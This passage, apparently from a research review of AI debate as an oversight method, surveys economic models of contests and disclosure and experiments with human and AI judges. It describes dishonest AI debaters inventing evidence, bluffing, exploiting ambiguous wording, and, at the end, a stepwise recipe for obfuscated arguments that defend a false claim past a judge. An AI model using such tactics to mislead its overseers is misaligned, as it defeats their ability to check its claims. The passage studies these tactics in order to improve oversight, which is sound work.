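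In Wang's model, two players' costs differ by a factor of c, which corresponds to k in a debate with no truth advantage. As r rises, both players try harder until the discouragement effect takes over. If c is above about 3.6, total effort is highest when c^r ≈ 4.68, so the r that maximizes total effort is lower when the players are less equal. For c = 6, it is about 0.86. The weaker player wins with probability 1/(1 + c^r), which is about 18% at the effort-maximizing r for any c above about 3.6.

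*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) shows that an organiser who wants the stronger player to win should choose a much sharper contest, with any r of 2 or more, while one who wants effort should keep r below 2. In a debate, the rule that best selects the stronger player also most reliably rewards a stronger liar.

The judge that draws out the most argument can also be nearly the most accurate. When a = 1, b = 2 and sides are assigned at random, the two debaters together argue most at s ≈ 1.2, provided that r is low enough for the equilibrium to exist. Accuracy there is 60%, one percentage point below its peak. The trade-off between argument and accuracy is larger when the debaters are equally strong. They then argue most at s ≈ 1.5, where the honest side wins 82% of the time, but a sharper judge would be right more often after hearing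 less argument.

### What a debater leaves out

A judge can also draw conclusions from what the debaters leave out, as long as the debaters can withhold evidence but not forge it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties then brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sufficiently sceptical judge may not need competition.

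Suppose a model is arguing that a program is safe and has a test report that scores the program from 0 to 10. The model can show the report or withhold it, but cannot alter it.

1. If the judge assumed an average score of 5 whenever the model stayed silent, the model would show every score above 5.
2. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, so the judge should lower its estimate to about 2.5. A model with a score of 3, 4 or 5 now does better by showing the report.
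3. The same reasoning applies again to the scores that remain, until only a model with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it.

A judge who treats a withheld report as a score of zero therefore always learns the score. Economists call this unravelling, and it works only if the judge knows that the report exists and which way the model is trying to push the verdict.

An informed opponent can make up for a naive judge. If the judge believes whatever it sees, the model will hide an unfavourable report, but an opponent with a copy will produce it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the result that all the information comes out if in every situation at least one party wants the truth known. Two debaters arguing for opposite answers meet that condition, since one of them always benefits from the truth.

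Rhetorical skill makes no difference in this theory, because the judge understands a piece of evidence equally well no matter who presents it. A weaker debater needs only to have the evidence its opponent is hiding. But debaters often differ in their access to evidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, for example, the honest side often missed the passage that would have settled the question.

### When one side can find more evidence

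Unravelling fails if a silent debater might have nothing to show. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who can verify what the parties submit but not what they know. The arbitrator therefore can't treat silence as an admission, and the best way to decide depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

A simple example, with much less detail than Shin's model, shows why. Two answers are equally likely to be right, and only the right one has a proof. When its own side is right, the weaker debater finds the proof 40% of the time and the stronger one 90% of the time. If neither produces a proof, the judge has to decide what to make of that:

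| If neither side has a proof, the judge | Right when the weaker side is honest | Right when the stronger side is honest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the stronger debater's answer | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Picks the weaker debater's answer | 100% | 90% | 95% |

If neither debater presents a proof, the stronger one's failure is more informative, because it would probably have found a proof if one existed. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 6 to 1 that the weaker debater is right. The stronger side should therefore carry the burden of proof.

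*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses this kind of inference to compare two opposing parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The parties produce better decisions even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. In the example, the two debaters find the proof 65% of the time on average. An investigator who finds it that often and otherwise guesses would be right 82.5% of the time. Two debaters who each find it 65% of the time do no better, but the unequal pair is right 95% of the time. Shin's 1996 draft of the paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more the decision gains from further improving its information.

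This is the opposite of the contest model's result for random sides, where any strength gap lowers average accuracy. The results differ because strength in the contest model makes any case more convincing, including a false one, while here it only helps a debater find genuine evidence. If the stronger debater could also fake a convincing proof half the time when it was wrong, the best possible accuracy in the example would fall from 95% to 80%. The judge also needs to know which debater is stronger. If it mixes them up, accuracy is 70%, as in the top row of the table.

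Evidence also takes effort to find. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered an employer who cannot observe how hard its agents search and can reward them only according to the final decision. A single neutral agent has little reason to look for arguments on both sides, because finding one on each side leads to the same decision as finding none. Two advocates with opposite goals each have a reason to search, so the employer learns more or pays less for the same information. The basic model assumes that both advocates are equally good at searching. If one rarely finds anything, it has less to gain from looking, and the employer has to depend mostly on the other.

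Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want. For the guarantee to hold in their model, each party must be able to supply, on its own, as much information as all of them could together. In their example of a case where this fails, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each sells more if its drug's quality stays unknown, so neither reveals anything, although both would earn more if they agreed to reveal everything. A debater who cannot find what its opponent can find does not meet the condition either, so the guarantee does not apply, though debaters with opposite goals may still reveal a great deal. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages, which a stronger debater might well try against a judge with limited attention.

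Even with genuine evidence, a judge can go wrong by comparing only the best item from each side. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court that does this with an inquisitorial court that averages a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose the strength of each item follows a bell curve. On average, the best of sixteen items will then be about 1.8 standard deviations stronger than a single item. A judge who compares the best items without knowing how many each side looked at will tend to favour whoever searched more. The judge could correct for this if told that one debater chose from sixteen drafts and the other had only one.

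### When showing evidence has a cost

An additional opponent can make a debater less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who may or may not have evidence, and who can hide it but not forge it. If showing evidence costs nothing, each party shows exactly what it would have shown with no one else present. A cost changes this in three steps:

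1. A debater with mildly favourable evidence keeps it back because the gain would not cover the cost. The judge suspects that it is hiding something bad, and so thinks worse of its case than the evidence warrants.
2. The debater expects evidence from an opponent to move the judge closer to the truth on average, which would partly correct that mistake.
3. Staying silent is therefore less damaging when there is an opponent, and the debater shows less than it would alone.

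A judge can be worse off with two opposed parties than with one, because the loss from adding an opponent can outweigh what the opponent contributes. Kartik and colleagues present this as qualifying Shin's case for adversarial procedures. The judge can also be worse off when one party becomes more likely to have evidence, because the other party responds by disclosing less. Their model lets the parties differ in how likely they are to be informed, but gives them the same cost of disclosure.

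Penalties for hiding evidence have the opposite effect. In 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. With penalties like this, each party's disclosures encourage the other to disclose more, and an extra party always helps the judge. A developer who charges debaters for every token is penalising disclosure. Penalising a debater when relevant evidence turns up that it had and left out would encourage disclosure, but the developer would need some way to discover what the debater knew.

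Letting the debaters expose each other's omissions can make the judge's decisions worse. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) models two parties who invest in information, choose what to disclose, and can then try to convince the judge that the other is withholding something. Decisions are worse than they would be without that last step, partly because both parties gather less information.

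### Rewarding the side with more arguments

The judge may still learn something when both sides have enough genuine evidence to look convincing. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) assume that the right side usually has more good arguments available, and design rules that let the judge detect which side has more without reading every argument.

In one example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to raise or lower productivity. Of 40 historical increases, 32 support one answer and 8 support the other. Two economists with opposite views know all 40, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell which answer is right just from seeing them. However, the economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, while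 the one with 8 can choose from only 70. If the politician announces a preference for something irrelevant, such as countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more sets is more likely to satisfy it.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this into two rules. Under one, for cases where neither debater knows what the other has available, the judge publishes a random ranking of every set either side might submit, and the higher-ranked submission wins. The side with more sets is more likely to have the top-ranked one, so in the example the wrong side wins only 70 times in 36,030.

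The second rule is for debaters who know each other's options. The judge marks about 0.45% of the possible sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for every pair of marked sets the judge chooses a winner at random beforehand. On average, the right side holds about 162 marked sets and the wrong side about 0.3. If the wrong side has one, the right side can almost always find a marked set that beats it. This rule picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. As the ratio of the right side's arguments to the wrong side's grows, the rule's error shrinks faster than one over any power of that ratio, while the ranking rule's error shrinks only in proportion to one over the ratio.

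Both results assume that each debater knows every argument on its side. Heckett and Conitzer don't consider a debater who overlooks some, but their ranking rule makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the liar finds all 8 of its examples and the honest side finds only some of its 32:

| Examples the honest side finds | Honest side wins if the judge asks for 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples |
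| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 80% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 67% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 43% | 35% | 18% |

Requiring more examples works like raising the judge's sensitivity. The honest side has four times as many examples to find because its claim is true, but if the dishonest side is more than four times as good at finding them, requiring more examples makes the honest side lose more often. The second rule is even harder for a weaker debater, which would have to know its opponent's arguments as well as its own.

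They also show that the best rule sometimes leaves the verdict partly to chance, even after the judge has seen both submissions. Giving the honest side more arguments can lower the best achievable accuracy if the debaters don't know each other's options. In their example, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, the judge can always pick the right winner when the honest side has only the move that beats its opponent's, but an honest side with all three moves no longer knows which one to play. In general, deciding whether an error-free rule exists for a given set of situations is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

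### Talk that nobody can check

All of these rules depend on arguments that a liar cannot make up. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analyses competitive debate as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that take no effort or resources to send and prove nothing. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge sensibly ignores them. In the worst case, the judge does no better than without a debate. Chen and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the 2024 experiments in which debate helped, because their result is only that competition by itself does not guarantee an improvement.

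For two debaters who both know the answer, the same assumptions imply a stronger, unstated result. If none of their talk can be checked, a debater can say exactly the same things whether it is right or wrong, and its chance of winning depends only on what the two sides say. The debaters therefore face the same zero-sum game whichever answer is correct, and each wins just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, whatever the judge's rule or the debaters' strengths. Strength decides who wins, so the verdict is evidence only of which debater is stronger. In the sensitivity formula, this is the case a = 0, where average accuracy is 50% for every s and every b.

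Real debates fall in between, since a judge can check some of the debaters' claims. Chen and colleagues tested how well pairs of different models found mistakes in other models' answers. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, on a measure that gives most weight to catching errors. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. In a preliminary test with three of the pairs, one debater also acted as the judge, so the comparison with a neutral judge is uncertain.

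A second type of debate, in which the models tried to reach agreement, did better than either model working alone only when the two were about equally good. Otherwise the stronger model tended to abandon a correct answer to reach agreement. The researchers propose instructing the models to add missing evidence and concede good points, which did better than either type of debate. In their theory, though, the gain depends on assuming that both debaters want the judge to be well informed, and a dishonest model could ignore the instruction.

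### More than two debaters

Adding debaters might help by outnumbering a liar. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models several agents who all know the right answer. They commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they disagree, each presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer. Unlike the sceptical judge in Milgrom and Roberts, this judge adds up the evidence without considering why an agent chose to show it. Evidence for the truth counts slightly more than evidence for a lie. Each agent mainly wants the judge to choose its answer, shares the credit with any others who gave the same answer, and slightly prefers the judge to be wrong.

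When there are two possible answers, every agent tells the truth if the number of agents is even and lies if it is odd, because the truth's small advantage matters only in a tie. With two agents, if the first lies, the second can win the tie by telling the truth and take all the credit, so the first does better to tell the truth and the second to agree. Three agents cannot tie, so the majority's answer wins, and the agents' slight preference for misleading the judge leads them to give the false one. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the judge to be right.

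Sornwanee assumes that all the agents argue equally well. In the same game, the result for two agents fails if the strength gap is larger than the truth's advantage. Suppose that the stronger agent's evidence for a lie outweighs the weaker agent's evidence for the truth. If the stronger agent answers first, it lies, and the weaker one agrees because half the credit is better than none, so the judge never hears a debate. If the weaker agent answers first, the stronger one contradicts it whatever it says, and wins. Since the weaker agent can't get any credit, it acts on its slight preference for misleading the judge. It tells the truth, because the stronger agent will then argue successfully for the lie.

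## How the judge's skill and tools change accuracy

A judge told to distrust unsupported claims still has to notice which claims lack support. The judges in experiments have included people, weaker and stronger AI models, and models with tools for checking what the debaters say. As in most debate research, the same model usually argues both sides, so the results are better evidence about the gap between the judge and the debaters than about a gap in strength between the debaters.

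### Judges who check the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in 2026. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The judge saw the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden information to reveal.

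The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also had another AI model read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
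| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes in score are too small to distinguish from zero. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge still did its own checking. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for why those pairings succeeded, because they tested only five. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve very few and still benefited.

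Two of their transcripts show the difference on a programming task that asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved a faulty program. With a critic, it learned that the total must be at least 2n − 1, although the program rejected only totals below n. The judge then made up its own test with three nodes, where the smallest possible total is 5, and found that the program accepted an impossible total.

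In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table in which the program treats zero as a special case and prints the right answer. The program has no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved solutions to 18% of the problems with a consultant and 8% with a critic, and it hardly ever rejected a correct solution in either case. By contrast, adding a second consultant made no significant difference in one pairing and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points in another.

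Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. A reply did help the weakened judge in the 2026 debate training by Kenton and colleagues, where the critic had learned to bluff. The critics here weren't trained to win, so a reply had less to correct.

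In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score. If this pattern holds, replacing a strong critic with an older, trusted but weaker one should lower the judge's accuracy towards the weaker critic's.

Improving the judge helped most when there was no critic. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was already debating, raised the score from 69 to 81 with a consultant, but only from 83 to 84 with a critic, because a critic gave little help to a judge with the same abilities.

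The judge's instructions also affected accuracy, though not in the same way for every judge. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Removing these instructions raised the smaller Qwen judge's consultancy score from 69 to 77 and left its debate score almost unchanged, so about half of debate's 14-point advantage in that pairing came from a prompt that worked badly for consultancy. In debates, the instructions sometimes led the judge to invent a bug and overrule two debaters who had correctly agreed that the program worked. But removing them lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted.

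### People compared with AI judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on ten unfamiliar topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

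People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so 58% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Because the group started below 50%, judges who abandoned their first answer and guessed would also have improved.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups (about 324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion. That gain is smaller than the first group's, but 59% is clearly better than chance. The pooled figures are calculated from the published percentages.

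The AI judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (debate group) | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the AI models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. People gained more from debate than the models did, but all of these models except Gemma still ended up more accurate than people. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little, and a persuasive liar could argue them out of correct answers.

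To give AI judges something to correct, the researchers told half of them to adopt the false general belief and the other half to adopt the true one. Average accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three large models. Among judges with the false belief, accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers also told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. The results may partly reflect how each model balanced those two instructions.

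Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge gap is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to need them, while the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. Human judges fit this explanation only if we assume they can follow arguments about facts they don't know. The researchers call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the judge gap separately from the other differences between people and language models.

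Combining judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When small groups of people voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43% to 63%, or from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate before voting did not raise accuracy further. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, three judges voting reached 54% and seven reached 56%, which is not a significant difference. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so seven of their votes provide much less information than seven independent votes. The earlier calculations of how majority voting helps or hurts accuracy assumed independent votes.

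### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, and the judges could question them between rounds.

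| Judges | Debate: before, then after | Consultancy: before, then after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64%, 71% | 63%, 56% |
| Sceptical | 62%, 69% | 59%, 64% |
| All | 63%, 70% | 61%, 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's most prominent figure, a 15-point advantage among mainstream judges, is larger because it compares debate with consultancy, which made those judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 5 points and could be due to chance.

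Consultancy did badly because judges tended to side with the consultant. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 40% of the time. Overall, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. The honest opponent in a debate therefore protected judges who were already right. A weaker honest opponent would presumably protect them less, bringing the result closer to consultancy.

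In a second study, Rahman and colleagues used AI judges. GPT-4o judges with no assigned identity reached 69.8% accuracy with debate, about the same as human judges. When the researchers gave them the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also had this information and could tailor their arguments to it. Tailoring did not reduce accuracy here, but both sides could do it equally well, and a stronger dishonest debater might be better at exploiting what it knows about a judge.

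A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged debates in both this study and the one by Carro and colleagues. Its accuracy on the COVID-19 claims was 70.7%, 19 points higher than with consultancy, but it became less accurate after reading debates about unfamiliar technologies. The questions differed, and the COVID-19 debaters could cite sources while the others argued from memory. Debate also helped AI judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, where debaters quoted from a story that the judge could not see. The evidence available to the debaters may therefore matter as much as the judge's ability.

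Judges are also more useful if they know when they might be wrong. In the human trials by Khan and colleagues, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. Carro and colleagues found that a similar threshold raised people's accuracy from 61% to 74%. A developer could send the uncertain cases to an expert. But these figures come from debates between evenly matched opponents, and a much stronger dishonest debater might make the judge confident in a wrong answer.

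### Why judges' ratings cannot settle the strength gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how judging and debating improve with general ability. They measured the general ability of 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their debate game, a judge read three rounds of argument and chose a side. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater. They used 20 questions from each of four datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with common misconceptions.

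On TruthfulQA, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, but its rating as a debater stayed flat. Two of the other datasets showed a similar pattern, and in the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debater rating to stay flat because the debaters oppose each other. If a better model argues both sides, the two improvements can cancel, as they do in the contest model.

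The line would be equally flat whether a strength gap between the debaters made no difference or decided every debate. The ratings therefore measure the judge gap and cannot show what happens when only the dishonest debater improves.

The 51.7% success rate at a gap of 400 general Elo points has the same limitation. It comes from a calculation about nested oversight, a chain of increasingly capable overseers. Smaller steps make each judgment easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. A judge who guesses in a single debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The other three games had success rates of 9% to 14%, but random play almost never wins them, so debate's higher figure does not mean it is safer.

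Experimenters would have to vary the honest debater, the dishonest debater and the judge independently to separate the two gaps. Khan and colleagues came closest by having three models judge the same tournament matches. The more capable judges responded more to both the truth and the debaters' skill, as in the earlier sensitivity calculation.

Other improvements to the judge probably have the same mixed effect. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by 4 points, but more votes didn't help further. Showing it a few example debates with the correct answers raised accuracy by up to 6 points. Both tests used equally skilled debaters. Against a much stronger liar, extra votes could make the judge wrong more often. Examples would help if they taught the judge to recognise good evidence and not just good debaters.

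### Quotations that a liar cannot forge

A tool can help a judge notice the truth without making the judge more responsive to the debaters' skill. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, for example, a program marked genuine quotations, and the judge was instructed to trust only those.

To test how much the tool mattered, the researchers ran three versions of the debate, in which debaters could use arguments with quotations, arguments alone, or quotations alone. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates and wrote both sides' cases, choosing the best of sixteen attempts each time.

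The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because it could not check them against the text, and the dishonest side could more easily invent an account of the story that fit the wrong answer. Verified quotations limit this kind of invention. The dishonest side can still choose a misleading passage or leave out an inconvenient one, but it cannot change the words. This resembles the theories in which a party can hide evidence but not forge it.

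In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations. Adding the debaters' own arguments helped the liar, who could explain away an awkward passage or make an irrelevant one seem important. The main experiments still included arguments because people found them easier to read and because real uses of language models involve them.

Banning free argument would remove much of a stronger liar's advantage in rhetoric. But it would not help the weaker, honest debater find the right passage, and poor use of evidence was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in the human trials. If the liar is stronger mainly because it searches the text better, allowing only quotations could even make that advantage matter more. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger, because both sides were the same model. The quotation checker's usefulness also depends on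 whether the judge heeds it, and AI judges sometimes believed quotations it had marked as unverified.

### When a few questions make a judge worse

A small 2026 experiment gave the judge a more flexible tool but got worse results. An AI model wrote descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge could not read them, but could ask another copy of Llama whether the text supported a particular claim. This fact-checker answered "yes", "no", or "not addressed".

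The table gives the share of debates the dishonest side won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was wrong four to five times as often with one or two questions as with none. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, because sampling error could explain most of the changes, though perhaps not the rise at two questions. The larger judge made no mistakes with twenty questions, but 39 debates are too few to show that twenty questions are better than none. A judge with a true error rate of 7% would make no mistakes in 39 debates about 6% of the time.

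The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without asking the fact-checker questions but got wrong when it asked them. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest side, and the fact-checker rejected the statement. In one case, according to the text, a government had paid a penalty. The judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The text did not mention whether there was a dispute, but the fact-checker answered no instead of "not addressed".

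About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes instead arose when it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, was told it was true, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. A dishonest debater can pass many such checks by mostly telling the truth.

The larger judge also gave too much weight to each of the fact-checker's answers. Without any questions it was right 98% of the time, or odds of about 50 to 1. If a fact-checker is right nine times out of ten, one unfavourable answer about a decisive claim should divide those odds by nine, leaving them above 5 to 1 in favour of the original answer. Confirming a statement that would be true whichever side was right should not change the odds.

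### When checking helps the weaker honest side

The fictional-continent debates gave checks little room to help, because the honest side was already winning almost all of them. A simple calculation shows what changes when the honest side is an underdog. Let p be its chance of winning without checks. Suppose that a check exposes a decisive falsehood and wins the debate for the honest side with probability q, and that it wrongly discredits the honest side and loses the debate with probability f. Otherwise the check changes nothing. The honest side's new chance is

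q + (1 − q − f)p = p + q(1 − p) − fp

So checking helps when q/f is greater than p/(1 − p), the honest side's odds of winning without it. The table uses q = 20% and f = 10%:

| Situation | Honest side wins without checks | Useful checks needed per harmful one | Honest side wins with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar three times as strong (θ = 2, r = 1) | 40% | 0.67 | 48% |
| Equal debaters (θ = 2) | 67% | 2 | 67% |
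| Llama 3 8B as judge | 81% | 4.4 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 98% | 52 | 89% |

The same imperfect tool can therefore reduce accuracy in an easy debate and improve it in a hard one. A tool may look useless or harmful in an experiment with equal debaters even though it would help against a stronger liar. However, the calculation treats q and f as fixed, and a stronger liar would try to change both. It could lower q by filling its case with true but irrelevant statements that attract the judge's questions. A weaker honest debater might also raise f by wording its claims carelessly, so that more of them fail checks.

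What the judge checks therefore matters. In the successful debates by Elasky and colleagues, the critic pointed the judge to a specific test, which the judge carried out. A weak debater can do this without being eloquent, as long as it knows which claim matters and the check is reliable. The judges in that study had to trace programs by hand, which left room for false objections. Critics wrongly rejected correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the programming tasks but in less than 2% of the grid puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the rate was higher for programming because a made-up account of what a program does is easier to believe. A judge that could run the program would catch many of these false objections.

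Automatic checks can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 tasks in a popular programming benchmark and flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a series one day shorter. Two debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but both programs failed the test. If a judge relied on a test like this, a dishonest critic could truthfully say that a correct program had failed it.

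A developer could let each side choose one of its opponent's claims for the judge to check. The weaker honest side would then only have to identify one decisive falsehood, not win the argument about it. This would not work against an obfuscated argument, because the honest side would not know which claim to choose.

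## Debate protocols in which extra computing power does not help the liar

In some debates, the rules lead the judge to the decisive claim no matter how strong the liar is. Suppose two debaters disagree about the closing balance of a bank account with 1,024 transactions. Calculating it takes 1,024 additions, and the judge has time to check only one. The liar says the balance is $9,100, and the honest side knows it is $9,000.

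1. The honest side asks the liar for the balance after transaction 512.
2. If the liar gives the correct balance, its mistake must come later, so the honest side chooses the second half. If the liar gives a wrong balance, the first half contains a mistake, so the honest side chooses that.
3. Either way, 512 transactions remain, with a correct balance at the start and a wrong one at the end. The honest side asks for the balance in the middle of these and chooses a half again.
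4. After ten halvings, one transaction remains. The liar now has to claim, for example, that a balance of $6,210 plus a deposit of $40 makes $6,350. The judge does the addition.

The liar can put its mistake anywhere, or spread it over many transactions, but at least one addition has to be wrong. No amount of searching will find a reply that makes 6,210 + 40 equal 6,350. If the honest side has to defend its own figure, a dishonest opponent will end up at a correct addition whichever halves it chooses. In the contest model, this truth advantage is so large that the strength gap no longer matters, so the organiser doesn't need a handicap or a cap on computing power.

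The honest side can be slower than the liar, but it still has to be accurate. At a third of the liar's speed, it takes three times as long and still wins. But if it chooses the wrong half 5% of the time, it gets all ten choices right in only about 60% of debates.

### How human debaters hid their errors

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get similar results from people arguing in ordinary language. *Writeup* describes the debates they ran in 2019 on tricky physics questions, in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

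In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The researchers therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, as in the bank account example. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. In a question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean either the ice and the air together or only the ice. A dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim its opponent attacked.

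The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. The copy's answer either commits the opponent to one meaning or contradicts the opponent. An AI debater is easy to copy, but the human debaters had to imitate copying, for example by going back and replaying part of the debate.

A harder problem came up next, when Elizabeth Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

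In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could create this situation on purpose. As far as they could tell, it was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They also gave a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F:

1. Choose some claim A that is as likely to be true as false.
2. Assert both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the implication, and otherwise it is A itself.
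3. Split each of the two assertions in a similar way, using new claims that are also as likely to be true as false. One of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.
4. Continue for as long as necessary.

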